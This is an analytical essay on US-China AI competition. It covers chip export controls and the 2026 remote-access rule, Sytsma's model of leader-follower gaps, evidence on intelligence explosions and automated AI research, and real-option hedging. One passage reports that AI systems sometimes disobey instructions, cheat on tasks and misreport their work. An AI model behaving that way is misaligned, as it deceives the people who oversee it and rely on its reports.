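
The United States had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, yet DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had nearly matched OpenAI. Critics of the controls concluded that scarcity had only led DeepSeek to use its chips better.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in an essay that month. He argued that V3's training cost roughly fit the usual decline in costs, since the model came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He also argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce spending on chips, because companies want to buy more ability when each dollar buys more of it. He expected AI that surpassed almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them.

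R1 was an imperfect test of the export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and could sell to China until Washington restricted those sales in 2023. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Suppose a capability takes 100 units of compute, and the leader has 300 units while the follower has 30. If a better training method cuts the requirement to 20 units, the follower can reach the capability too. But the leader can use the same method, especially if the follower publishes it, and still has ten times as much compute for the next capability. R1 was good evidence that controls can't keep a follower below a fixed level for long, but weak evidence that the follower could keep up with the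 leader. A state that mainly wants diffusion may only need to reach a fixed level.

### Tightening, loosening and tightening again

Leaders do not always tighten controls when a follower comes close. After R1, three of the five main decisions on American controls loosened them.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, just before R1 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and new checks on chip foundries | Tighter |
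| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip made for that market | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, and Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent | Looser |
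| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Diffusion Rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the foundry checks in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They applied to companies such as TSMC that make chips to other firms' designs, and were meant to stop Chinese designers from obtaining restricted chips through these companies. The Biden administration issued both rules a few days before R1's release.

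Sacks supported looser controls because he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own. Nvidia agreed, and Transformer reports that an industry group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tighter controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the return of H20 sales to a trade deal over Chinese rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets.

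Loosening the rules didn't bring many sales to China itself. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese companies still wanted the chip for use abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites a House disclosure that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

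### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips can rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The limit also covers linked sites, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), so a provider can't avoid it by splitting the work among several buildings.

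The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and makes it harder for foundries to clear chips for Chinese designers. But it formally ends the Diffusion Rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removes an export control on the weights of advanced models.

Estimates of the share of Chinese compute at stake range from about a fifth to nearly a third. ChinaTalk's model gives a fifth overall and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later China will reach a given amount of frontier compute. It estimates that each additional tenth of the rented compute the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop about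 half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The delay in model ability would probably be shorter, because followers can still copy.

Enforcement is the main uncertainty. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses videos for TikTok users. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that a broad reading of this exemption would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through." The rule also doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

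Even so, companies reacted quickly. Tencent's president told investors that a future model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its target for building data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia and that Z.ai (Zhipu) might have to delay its next model until at least early 2027. These are early signs, and a company that is late for other reasons could blame the rule.

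The newspaper also reports the main objection, that the rule could strengthen the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. If Chinese developers can't rely on foreign chips, they have more reason to accept worse domestic ones and pay to improve them. A leader that tightens controls gains time but risks making those controls ineffective later.

### What the Shenzhen summit changed

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The meeting didn't change chip policy. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the talks, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Trump suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

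The two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the trip's outcome as mostly agreements to keep talking.

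"You have to understand, China makes chips too," Trump said, adding that if American companies didn't sell chips, the Chinese would make their own. He was still willing to see no American chips go to China at all.

China held back from retaliating. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the new restrictions violated the two presidents' understandings. But a few days after the summit, China extended its pause on export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. China can still reimpose the curbs. A leader that needs a follower's minerals has to consider that before it closes access completely.

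### How large a lead is enough?

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced AI. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. He wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible" to give democracies room to be careful.

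If the follower keeps its speed, a leader working at half that speed loses a seven-month lead in 14 months, and one that stops loses it in seven. Doubling the lead doubles both times.

But a follower that depends on copying would slow down too. In the illustrative race described earlier, a follower that added 1.2 points of its own per release settled 2 points behind a leader that gained 6 per release. If the leader gained only 3, the same follower would settle level with it but never pull ahead. If the follower did no research of its own, it would stay behind however slowly the leader moved. Amodei's limit is therefore too strict for a pure copier and closest to the truth for a follower whose own research is strong.

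Zilan Qian objects that nobody knows how large the lead has to be. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and no one had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

She attributes this to what she calls the "but China" bundle, six supposed Chinese strengths that people use to argue against slowing down. Three are inputs (talent, electricity and data), and three are uses (commercial products, open-weight models and diffusion). She thinks people exaggerate these strengths by confusing plans with achievements, resources with ability, and striking examples with the whole picture. China's supposed data advantage is one example. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and China's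 big platforms block outside crawlers, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same Western internet.

American policy before R1 supports her. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible", as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). He was talking about chips, not AI models, but China's models were much further behind then than they are now, so a close follower can't have been the only reason for seeking such a lead.

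Qian is less convincing when she plays down China's strengths in using AI. These strengths may matter little for a slowdown of a few months, but a leader that thinks power comes from diffusion has reason to worry about them, and a larger lead at the frontier wouldn't help. It also isn't always irrational for officials not to say how large a lead they need. The value of a lead depends on the speed of takeoff, so they can't know how much they need if they don't know that speed.

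Amodei could be right that a lead makes caution possible, while Qian is right that the leader will never use it that way, however large it grows. One way to prevent this would be for leaders to commit in advance to being more cautious once their lead reaches a specific size. American laboratories could, for example, promise to spend six extra months on safety testing once an independent index put their lead at 12 months. Without such a promise, a larger lead may only make the next increase seem worth protecting.

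### Reacting to the follower, or to rivals at home?

The evidence that a close follower made American companies spend more is weak. In early January 2025, before R1's release, Microsoft announced plans to invest $80 billion in data centres. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, the day after the release, when hardly anyone in Washington had noticed the model. Altman's promise to bring releases forward is the most direct evidence, but OpenAI had already said in December that it would release o3-mini, its next small reasoning model, around the end of January, and it did.

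American companies were also citing China to argue against regulation long before it came close to catching up. Transformer notes that Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting American technology would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The companies wanted lighter regulation at home regardless of what China did, so their warnings are poor evidence of how they would have behaved without a follower.

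Leaders' moves to close access are much more clearly linked to the follower. When Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, it named the Chinese companies it accused of the practice. Similarly, the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the chip rule as a step to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models.

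Domestic politics probably explains the rule's timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Reuters reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department was rushing to appear tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* made the same connection. But ChinaTalk says that policy experts had wanted such a rule for a year and that the Treasury and the National Security Council were behind its drafting. A week later Trump pressed Nvidia's board into bringing Huang back, which makes it harder to believe that competition with China was the administration's only concern.

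Washington may also limit Americans' access to Chinese AI. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers worry it will restrict or ban their open-weight models. A ban would be a clear response to the follower's success, but it would also protect American companies from cheap competition.

The United States, as the leader, has done less to pay for diffusion. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls for faster public procurement, fewer regulations and quicker construction of AI infrastructure. It also promotes American technology abroad, which Sacks described as a contest with China's technology. But most of these measures remove obstacles for AI companies and don't pay hospitals or factories to adopt AI. Companies that would sell more under the plan had also lobbied for much of it, so pressure from a close follower was at most one cause.

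Negotiation is the hardest response to explain. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A leader has little reason to negotiate limits with a country that can't build dangerous AI, so China's progress was probably a condition for the talks. But Trump gave a different reason for the guardrails, saying the technology might be "too super". He also had reason to want a success abroad, because he was dealing with technology outages at home and had just lost the midterm elections.

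Trump had long argued that regulating AI would help China win. Binding limits on both countries would address that objection, but neither government has published any.

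## When does following fail if AI progress speeds up?

A follower can keep copying at its usual speed and still fall further behind. Suppose it always trails the leader by four months, about the average lag Epoch found for open-weight models in early 2026. If the leader's capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable, and the follower would have to cut its lag to one month to restore the twofold gap.

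AI progress has already sped up on one measure, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, showing that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. With a four-month lag between them, the leader's systems could handle tasks 1.5 times as long as the follower's at the earlier pace, and can handle tasks 2.5 times as long at the later one.

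A follower can tolerate a gap of that size if it stays constant, but following fails when the leader's advantage starts to compound.

### Three gaps that feed one another

In his RAND report of February 2026, Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology (T), how widely they deploy it (D) and the hardware they have to run it (H). He measures each gap in logarithms, so zero means the two are level and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. Together these gaps produce a gap in income (Y). The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years. After that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

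- T changes by λT × T + β × D
- D changes by λD × D + ρ × T
- H changes by λH × H + μ × Y

Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. A negative λ means that the gap shrinks as the follower catches up, and a positive λ means that the gap reinforces itself. The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), better AI spreads further (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If a hardware shortage limits the leader's deployment, the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

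When hardware is plentiful, an early lead fades only if

**λT + λD < 0 and λT × λD > β × ρ.**

In words, the gaps must shrink by themselves, and they must shrink fast enough to outweigh the loop between learning and deployment. When hardware is short and investment responds quickly, the main condition becomes

**λT × (λH + μ) > β × μ,**

with both factors on the left negative. The loop now runs through income and hardware instead.

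Sytsma illustrates the model with four archetypes, all starting from the same six-month head start.

| Archetype | λT | λD and λH | β | ρ | μ | Gap over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Closes quickly |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Persists within limits |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Widens enormously |
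| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Widens enormously, and fast |

In the flywheel case, each gap would close on its own, yet the lead grows because β × ρ (0.81) exceeds the product of the two λs (0.04). The gap, measured in logarithms, grows by about 70 per cent a year when chips are plentiful and about 15 per cent a year when they are short.

The stable gap passes the test only when hardware is short, since 0.015 is greater than 0.01. With plentiful hardware it would fail, since 0.0225 is less than 0.08. A follower in that position depends on the leader's shortage of chips and power, so a building boom in the leader's country could turn a tolerable gap into a growing one.

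### How fast could a lead in technology feed itself?

The model is most sensitive to λT, which Sytsma lets range from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. He derives the top of the range from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, who study what would happen if AI took over AI research. Better software currently doubles the effective power of a given stock of chips about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding three times the present rate. He also assumes that half of the gain would count towards the technology gap and that a quarter of it would survive the follower's copying. The result is

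**0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 a year.**

Studies of how much AI progress has come from better algorithms give the half some support. The quarter is a guess, and it matters a great deal to a follower because it describes how well copying works. If half of the extra speed survived copying, the upper bound would be about 1. Sytsma's sources also allow for research six times as fast, which would raise the upper bound to about 0.9 even with his other assumptions unchanged.

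The calculation also has a looser step. It estimates how fast a leader with automated research would increase its lead, but the model uses that number as the exponential growth rate of an existing gap. The two match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For smaller leads, the model understates the speed of the early stage of an intelligence explosion.

### How often does the lead become permanent?

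Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, a gap that would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

This happened in about half of the runs. The share ranged from 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast investment. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start lasted. In the remaining 28 per cent, the gap was widening but hadn't reached a hundredfold. The leader in those runs was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, so a follower might barely notice that kind of decisive advantage within a generation.

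These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his parameters, so they are not probabilities. He drew λT evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which means about five-eighths of his runs assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 made that assumption. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and two through the development flywheel alone.

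A hundredfold gap arose in roughly 78 per cent of the runs in which technological progress was self-reinforcing, but in only 5 or 6 per cent of the others. Someone who put the chance of self-reinforcing progress at one in ten would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 13 per cent of cases instead of 51.

The type of feedback also determines how long the follower has. In Sytsma's plain-language account of the results, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years with one, though some runs with one took only three years.

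### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma next tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial slows the leader's research and makes it harder for the leader to get hardware. Ecosystem containment uses standards and purchasing rules to limit the spread of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by the twentieth year, among runs that would otherwise have reached one.

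| What widened the gap | Follower's policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Hardware or deployment | Full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Hardware or deployment | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Acting early helped more than acting forcefully. In an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small, and the chance of success fell quickly after that.

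The policies do poorly against an explosion partly because Sytsma gave them small effects. Strong denial lowers λT by 0.06, but the positive values he drew average 0.25, so the technology lead usually remains self-reinforcing. A policy that lowered λT by 0.3 would do much better in the model, though it's hard to say how a government could achieve that. The results for hardware and deployment are rough because they come from only about 80 runs.

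Few followers could carry out full-stack denial. It requires some control over the leader's chips, factories or power supply, and at present the United States has far more control over China's chips than the reverse. China's nearest equivalent is its control over some critical minerals. But the model tracks only gaps, so a follower copying faster has the same effect as a leader slowing down. Better copying is probably the more realistic policy.

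### What the model assumes

Because Sytsma treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, a country in his model can keep adding output by running more AI. If people remained necessary for some of the work, extra AI would add less, and a technological lead would turn into income more slowly. In his appendix, he finds that this would change the timing of a decisive advantage without ruling one out.

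The model also has only two economies, which produce a single good and don't trade with each other. It leaves out allies, wars and accidents, and assumes that both sides keep control of their AI. Its rates never change, although Sytsma notes that copying might become more rewarding as the gap grows, which could make the lead level off at a very large size instead of widening forever.

The assumption about copying speed may be the most doubtful one for AI. Sytsma's fastest decay rate for a technology gap, −0.30, halves the gap in about 2.3 years. He based the range on studies of how quickly ordinary research loses its value, but followers in AI have been matching particular models within four to seven months. If they could halve a gap in six months, λT would be about −1.4. Even the extreme flywheel in the table would then pass the test once hardware ran short, with 0.14 against 0.09. Sytsma's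 ranges probably somewhat overstate the chance of a non-explosive loss of contact, as long as leaders keep releasing models that others can copy.

### Would a flywheel favour the country that deploys faster?

A deployment flywheel can lock in a lead without any self-improving AI, so following can fail even if progress stays gradual. But the same flywheel could also favor the follower, because the equations for T and D don't depend on which country reached the frontier first. If the follower deploys much more widely, D is negative and reduces T.

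In the flywheel archetype with plentiful hardware, the two λs are equal and β equals ρ, so the country that is ahead on the sum of T and D eventually wins. If the leader's technology is 1.6 times as good (T = 0.5) but the follower deploys AI twice as widely (D = −0.7), the sum is −0.2, and the follower would catch up in technology after about a year and then pull ahead. Sytsma writes that China's capacity for large-scale deployment and construction offers it routes to an advantage that don't depend on frontier models, and that export controls aimed at those models may not be enough.

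The main objection concerns hardware. The model limits the leader's deployment when that deployment outgrows the hardware gap, but it doesn't limit a follower that deploys more than the leader with fewer chips, as hardware would in reality. In the simulations, the pure flywheel almost never lasted, because deployment soon ran into a shortage of hardware. After that, the outcome depended on the loop from income to hardware, which the country with more money and chips would usually win.

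The follower would also have to learn from its deployment. β would stay small if factories kept their data to themselves or if most deployment were AI assistants on phones. The flywheel therefore helps a follower that has enough chips, collects useful data and uses them to improve its next models. Few countries other than China could probably meet all three conditions, and China is short of chips.

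### Could software improve itself fast enough?

Nearly all the worst outcomes in Sytsma's runs came from self-reinforcing technology, so a follower needs to judge whether AI is likely to be self-reinforcing. Forethought, the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's paper, summarises their argument that soon after AI could do the whole job of an AI researcher, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These would then set off a software intelligence explosion, which Eth and Davidson think could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months.

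But new ideas get harder to find, which slows progress. Whether progress speeds up overall depends on r, roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough researchers to make the next round faster, while below 1 progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Using the averages behind those estimates, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

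This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 90 per cent ranges for two of the three estimates extend below 1. All three estimates come from years when companies were also buying far more chips, so some of the progress that researchers credited to better ideas may have required more compute. If so, the true r would be lower when the stock of chips is fixed. It could also be higher, because the estimates leave out most gains from post-training and tools.

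The supporting work is not very independent either. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledges that, like Eth and Davidson's paper, it relies heavily on estimates from one 2024 study. Sytsma's upper bound comes from Eth and Davidson, who also co-wrote the 22-author paper by Chan and colleagues. Other co-authors of that paper work at OpenAI and Anthropic, although Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it too.

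### The compute objection

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, which takes compute. If thinking can't replace experiments, adding millions of researchers to a fixed stock of chips soon achieves little. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries.

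Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on how compute is measured. When they measured it in raw calculations, they found that laboratories responded to cheaper compute by using much more of it per researcher. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and any figure above 1 means that compute and researchers can readily replace each other. But frontier models kept growing, so a full-scale experiment needed more compute. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

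Neither result deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It is still unclear how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they predict it well, compute is a weak limit on AI progress.

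Eth and Davidson recognise the problem and reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. That reply fails in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where the same improvements also increase the effective size of frontier models, so the number of frontier experiments stays the same. Some other models omit the problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute for training and experiments.

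The generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor, also limits how fast progress can accelerate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can't shoot towards infinity unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a frontier model can now take three months or more. Laboratories can improve an existing model in the meantime, but nobody knows how much improvement that would allow.

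Followers are safer when leaders take longer to build each generation of AI. If each generation took three months, a leader could finish at most two during a follower's four-month lag. If each were three times as capable as the last, the gap would be no more than ninefold. If the generation time fell to two weeks, the leader could finish eight, and the gap would be more than 6,000-fold. Gains would probably shrink as the cycles got shorter, so the second figure isn't a serious forecast, but it shows why a follower should care more about how quickly leaders can build successors than about the size of any one improvement.

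### How much AI research does AI already do?

Chan and colleagues collect the evidence up to September 2026. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. Some simple extrapolations suggest that AI will complete research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

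The same paper lists serious weaknesses. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. The most striking figures also come from the companies themselves, and a company about to sell shares benefits from appearing close to automating research.

AI can write a large share of code without greatly speeding up research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress would accelerate without more staff or chips if each additional point on Epoch's Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Its rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent. Over ten points, gains of 9 per cent compound to about 2.4 times the original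 productivity, compared with about 4 times for gains of 15 per cent.

They conclude that AI's self-improvement isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. They describe their calculation as back-of-the-envelope, and it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. It is still the best single check on the companies' claims because it measures the effect on research rather than the amount of code.

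They also point out that AI could get much better at the narrow skill of improving AI without improving as quickly at other valuable work. That would help a follower interested in diffusion, because the leader might have a far better research system while its hospitals and factories used AI only slightly better than the follower's did.

The evidence makes some acceleration likely and an explosion possible but unproven. A follower planning for the next two years has reason to worry about acceleration even if it doubts there will be an explosion. Following fails if the follower's lag becomes long compared with the leader's doubling time, and that can happen without runaway growth.

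### When there is nothing to copy

Followers need leaders to keep releasing models, but Chan and colleagues note that companies use their research-automating systems internally first, and that a company could automate much of its work before outsiders knew. Three months of private use would turn a four-month lag into a seven-month one. If capability doubles every four months, the leader would then be 3.4 times as capable as the follower instead of twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader would be 128 times as capable instead of 16 times.

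Leaders have had a strong reason to release models quickly, because new ones bring in most of the money. Self-improvement could change that if a model's work on its successor became worth more than its sales. A company short of chips would then sell less access to its models and use more of its computing capacity itself. Amodei, whom Whitfill and Wu quote, wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" this way. But the company would still have to pay for its data centres, so it might sell older models while keeping the best ones private. Followers could then have a steady supply of outdated models to copy.

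In Sytsma's terms, secrecy makes λT less negative because less of each gain reaches the follower. Secrecy would therefore remove much of the protection that fast copying now provides. Ord likewise expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

### A copied model without the means to use it

A follower short of chips can run fewer copies of a model, which would also slow its automated research. Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers a leading company could run by dividing the text it can generate in a day by the text needed for one day of research. OpenAI can produce about 10 trillion tokens of text a day. If one day of research takes about 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

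A follower with a tenth of the compute could run two million automated researchers. In the growth model behind the 17-month calculation, the speed of research rises at least in proportion to the number of automated researchers. Working alone from the same starting point, the follower would therefore need at least ten times as long to make the same progress, or about 14 years. It would do better to keep copying, but only if the leader released something to copy.

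The size of this handicap depends on whether compute for experiments limits AI progress, which is disputed. If it does, the extra researchers matter less, and both sides will move more slowly. The follower would have more time, but it would not narrow the gap because the leader would still have more chips for experiments.

Self-improvement also takes more than a capable model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as improvement of the whole system, including the processes for generating, testing, training and deploying each successor. Some of the possible gain may be lost at those stages, and the length of each cycle determines how quickly any gain appears. A laboratory that has relied on distillation has copied the leader's results but not its testing and training systems. ByteDance's worry that copying hides the quality of a team's own work would matter more in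 self-improvement than in ordinary competition.

### When the warning comes too late

A government might plan to follow until AI research starts to accelerate, and then race. Chan and colleagues' calculated path shows the difficulty with this plan. The table assumes that the follower accelerates as the leader does, always four months later.

| Months after AI takes over research at the leading company | Leader's software quality relative to the follower's |
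|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 times |
| 6 | 2.0 times |
| 12 | 3.2 times |
| 17 | 20 times |

Almost nothing changes for the first half-year. The lag, the figure most comparisons of Chinese and American AI report, would be four months in every row. A follower that watched only the lag would see no deterioration while the leader went from twice to 20 times as good as the follower. It should watch the leader's doubling time instead, but the signs of a change would appear first inside private companies.

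Chan and colleagues argue that even the governments of the countries where these companies operate get too little information, because reporting rules mostly don't cover how companies use AI in their own research. A foreign government would usually get even less. It could look for indirect signs, such as a leader buying chips while offering fewer services, but there could be ordinary commercial reasons for that.

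The warning might come earlier for two reasons. AI may surpass people in some fields well before others, as Mazarr expects. The acceleration could also be slower than in the table, or stop early, if compute or training time became a bottleneck. Neither would help a government that insisted on certainty before acting. Sytsma argues that waiting is a strategic choice, because the harm from delay grows faster the longer a government waits.

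Building the computing capacity to race takes longer than the warning would last. According to figures Sytsma collected, a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build, and a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years. If a follower began building both on the day the leader automated its research, then after the 17 months shown in the table it would have perhaps one finished data centre and no new source of chips to fill it.

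## Can a follower keep the option to race later?

A government that can't build enough computing capacity after a warning has to build some beforehand. This spending is a hedge that lets the follower stay out of the race for now and join later if its doubts about AGI turn out to be wrong.

### The value of waiting

Economists call such an opportunity a real option. A financial call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A real option is the same kind of right to invest in a factory or a research programme. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* uses this comparison to explain why waiting can be worthwhile when an investment is hard to undo and its payoff is uncertain.

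*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one product a year forever, with no running costs. The product sells for $100 today. Next year its price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a company that builds now can expect a profit of $300 in today's money. A company that waits a year and builds only if the price rises can expect $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. Waiting is more profitable because the company avoids paying $800 for a factory that would be worth only $550 if the price fell.

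McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a company may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. A government unsure about AGI might conclude that it should follow now and decide later whether to race.

But the company in Pindyck's example can build the same factory next year on the same terms. Pindyck notes that a company may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, and a decisive AGI would create that kind of market. The company also pays nothing to keep its option, while a follower has to keep paying for chips and researchers or lose the option.

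### When is a hedge worth its price?

A government might put the chance of a decisive AGI at 0.2. As in the earlier examples, racing costs 6 more than following, winning instead of losing is worth 200, and a follower gains 4 from diffusion if AGI isn't decisive. If racing gives the government a one-in-five chance of winning, racing from the start is worse than following by 1.2.

Now suppose the government can pay 2 for a hedge. If it then learns that AGI will be decisive, it can sprint at a further cost of 8, which is more than 6 because it has to hurry. If the warning comes early enough to give it a 15 per cent chance of winning, the sprint is worth 0.15 × 200 − 8 = 22. The hedge is then worth

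0.2 × 22 − 2 = 2.4.

If the warning comes so late that the chance of winning is only 2 per cent, the sprint is worth 0.02 × 200 − 8 = −4. The government would be better off not sprinting, and its spending on the hedge would have been wasted.

| Policy | Value compared with following, if the warning comes in time | Value if the warning comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Follow without a hedge | 0 | 0 |
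| Race from the start | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Follow with a hedge | 2.4 | −2 |

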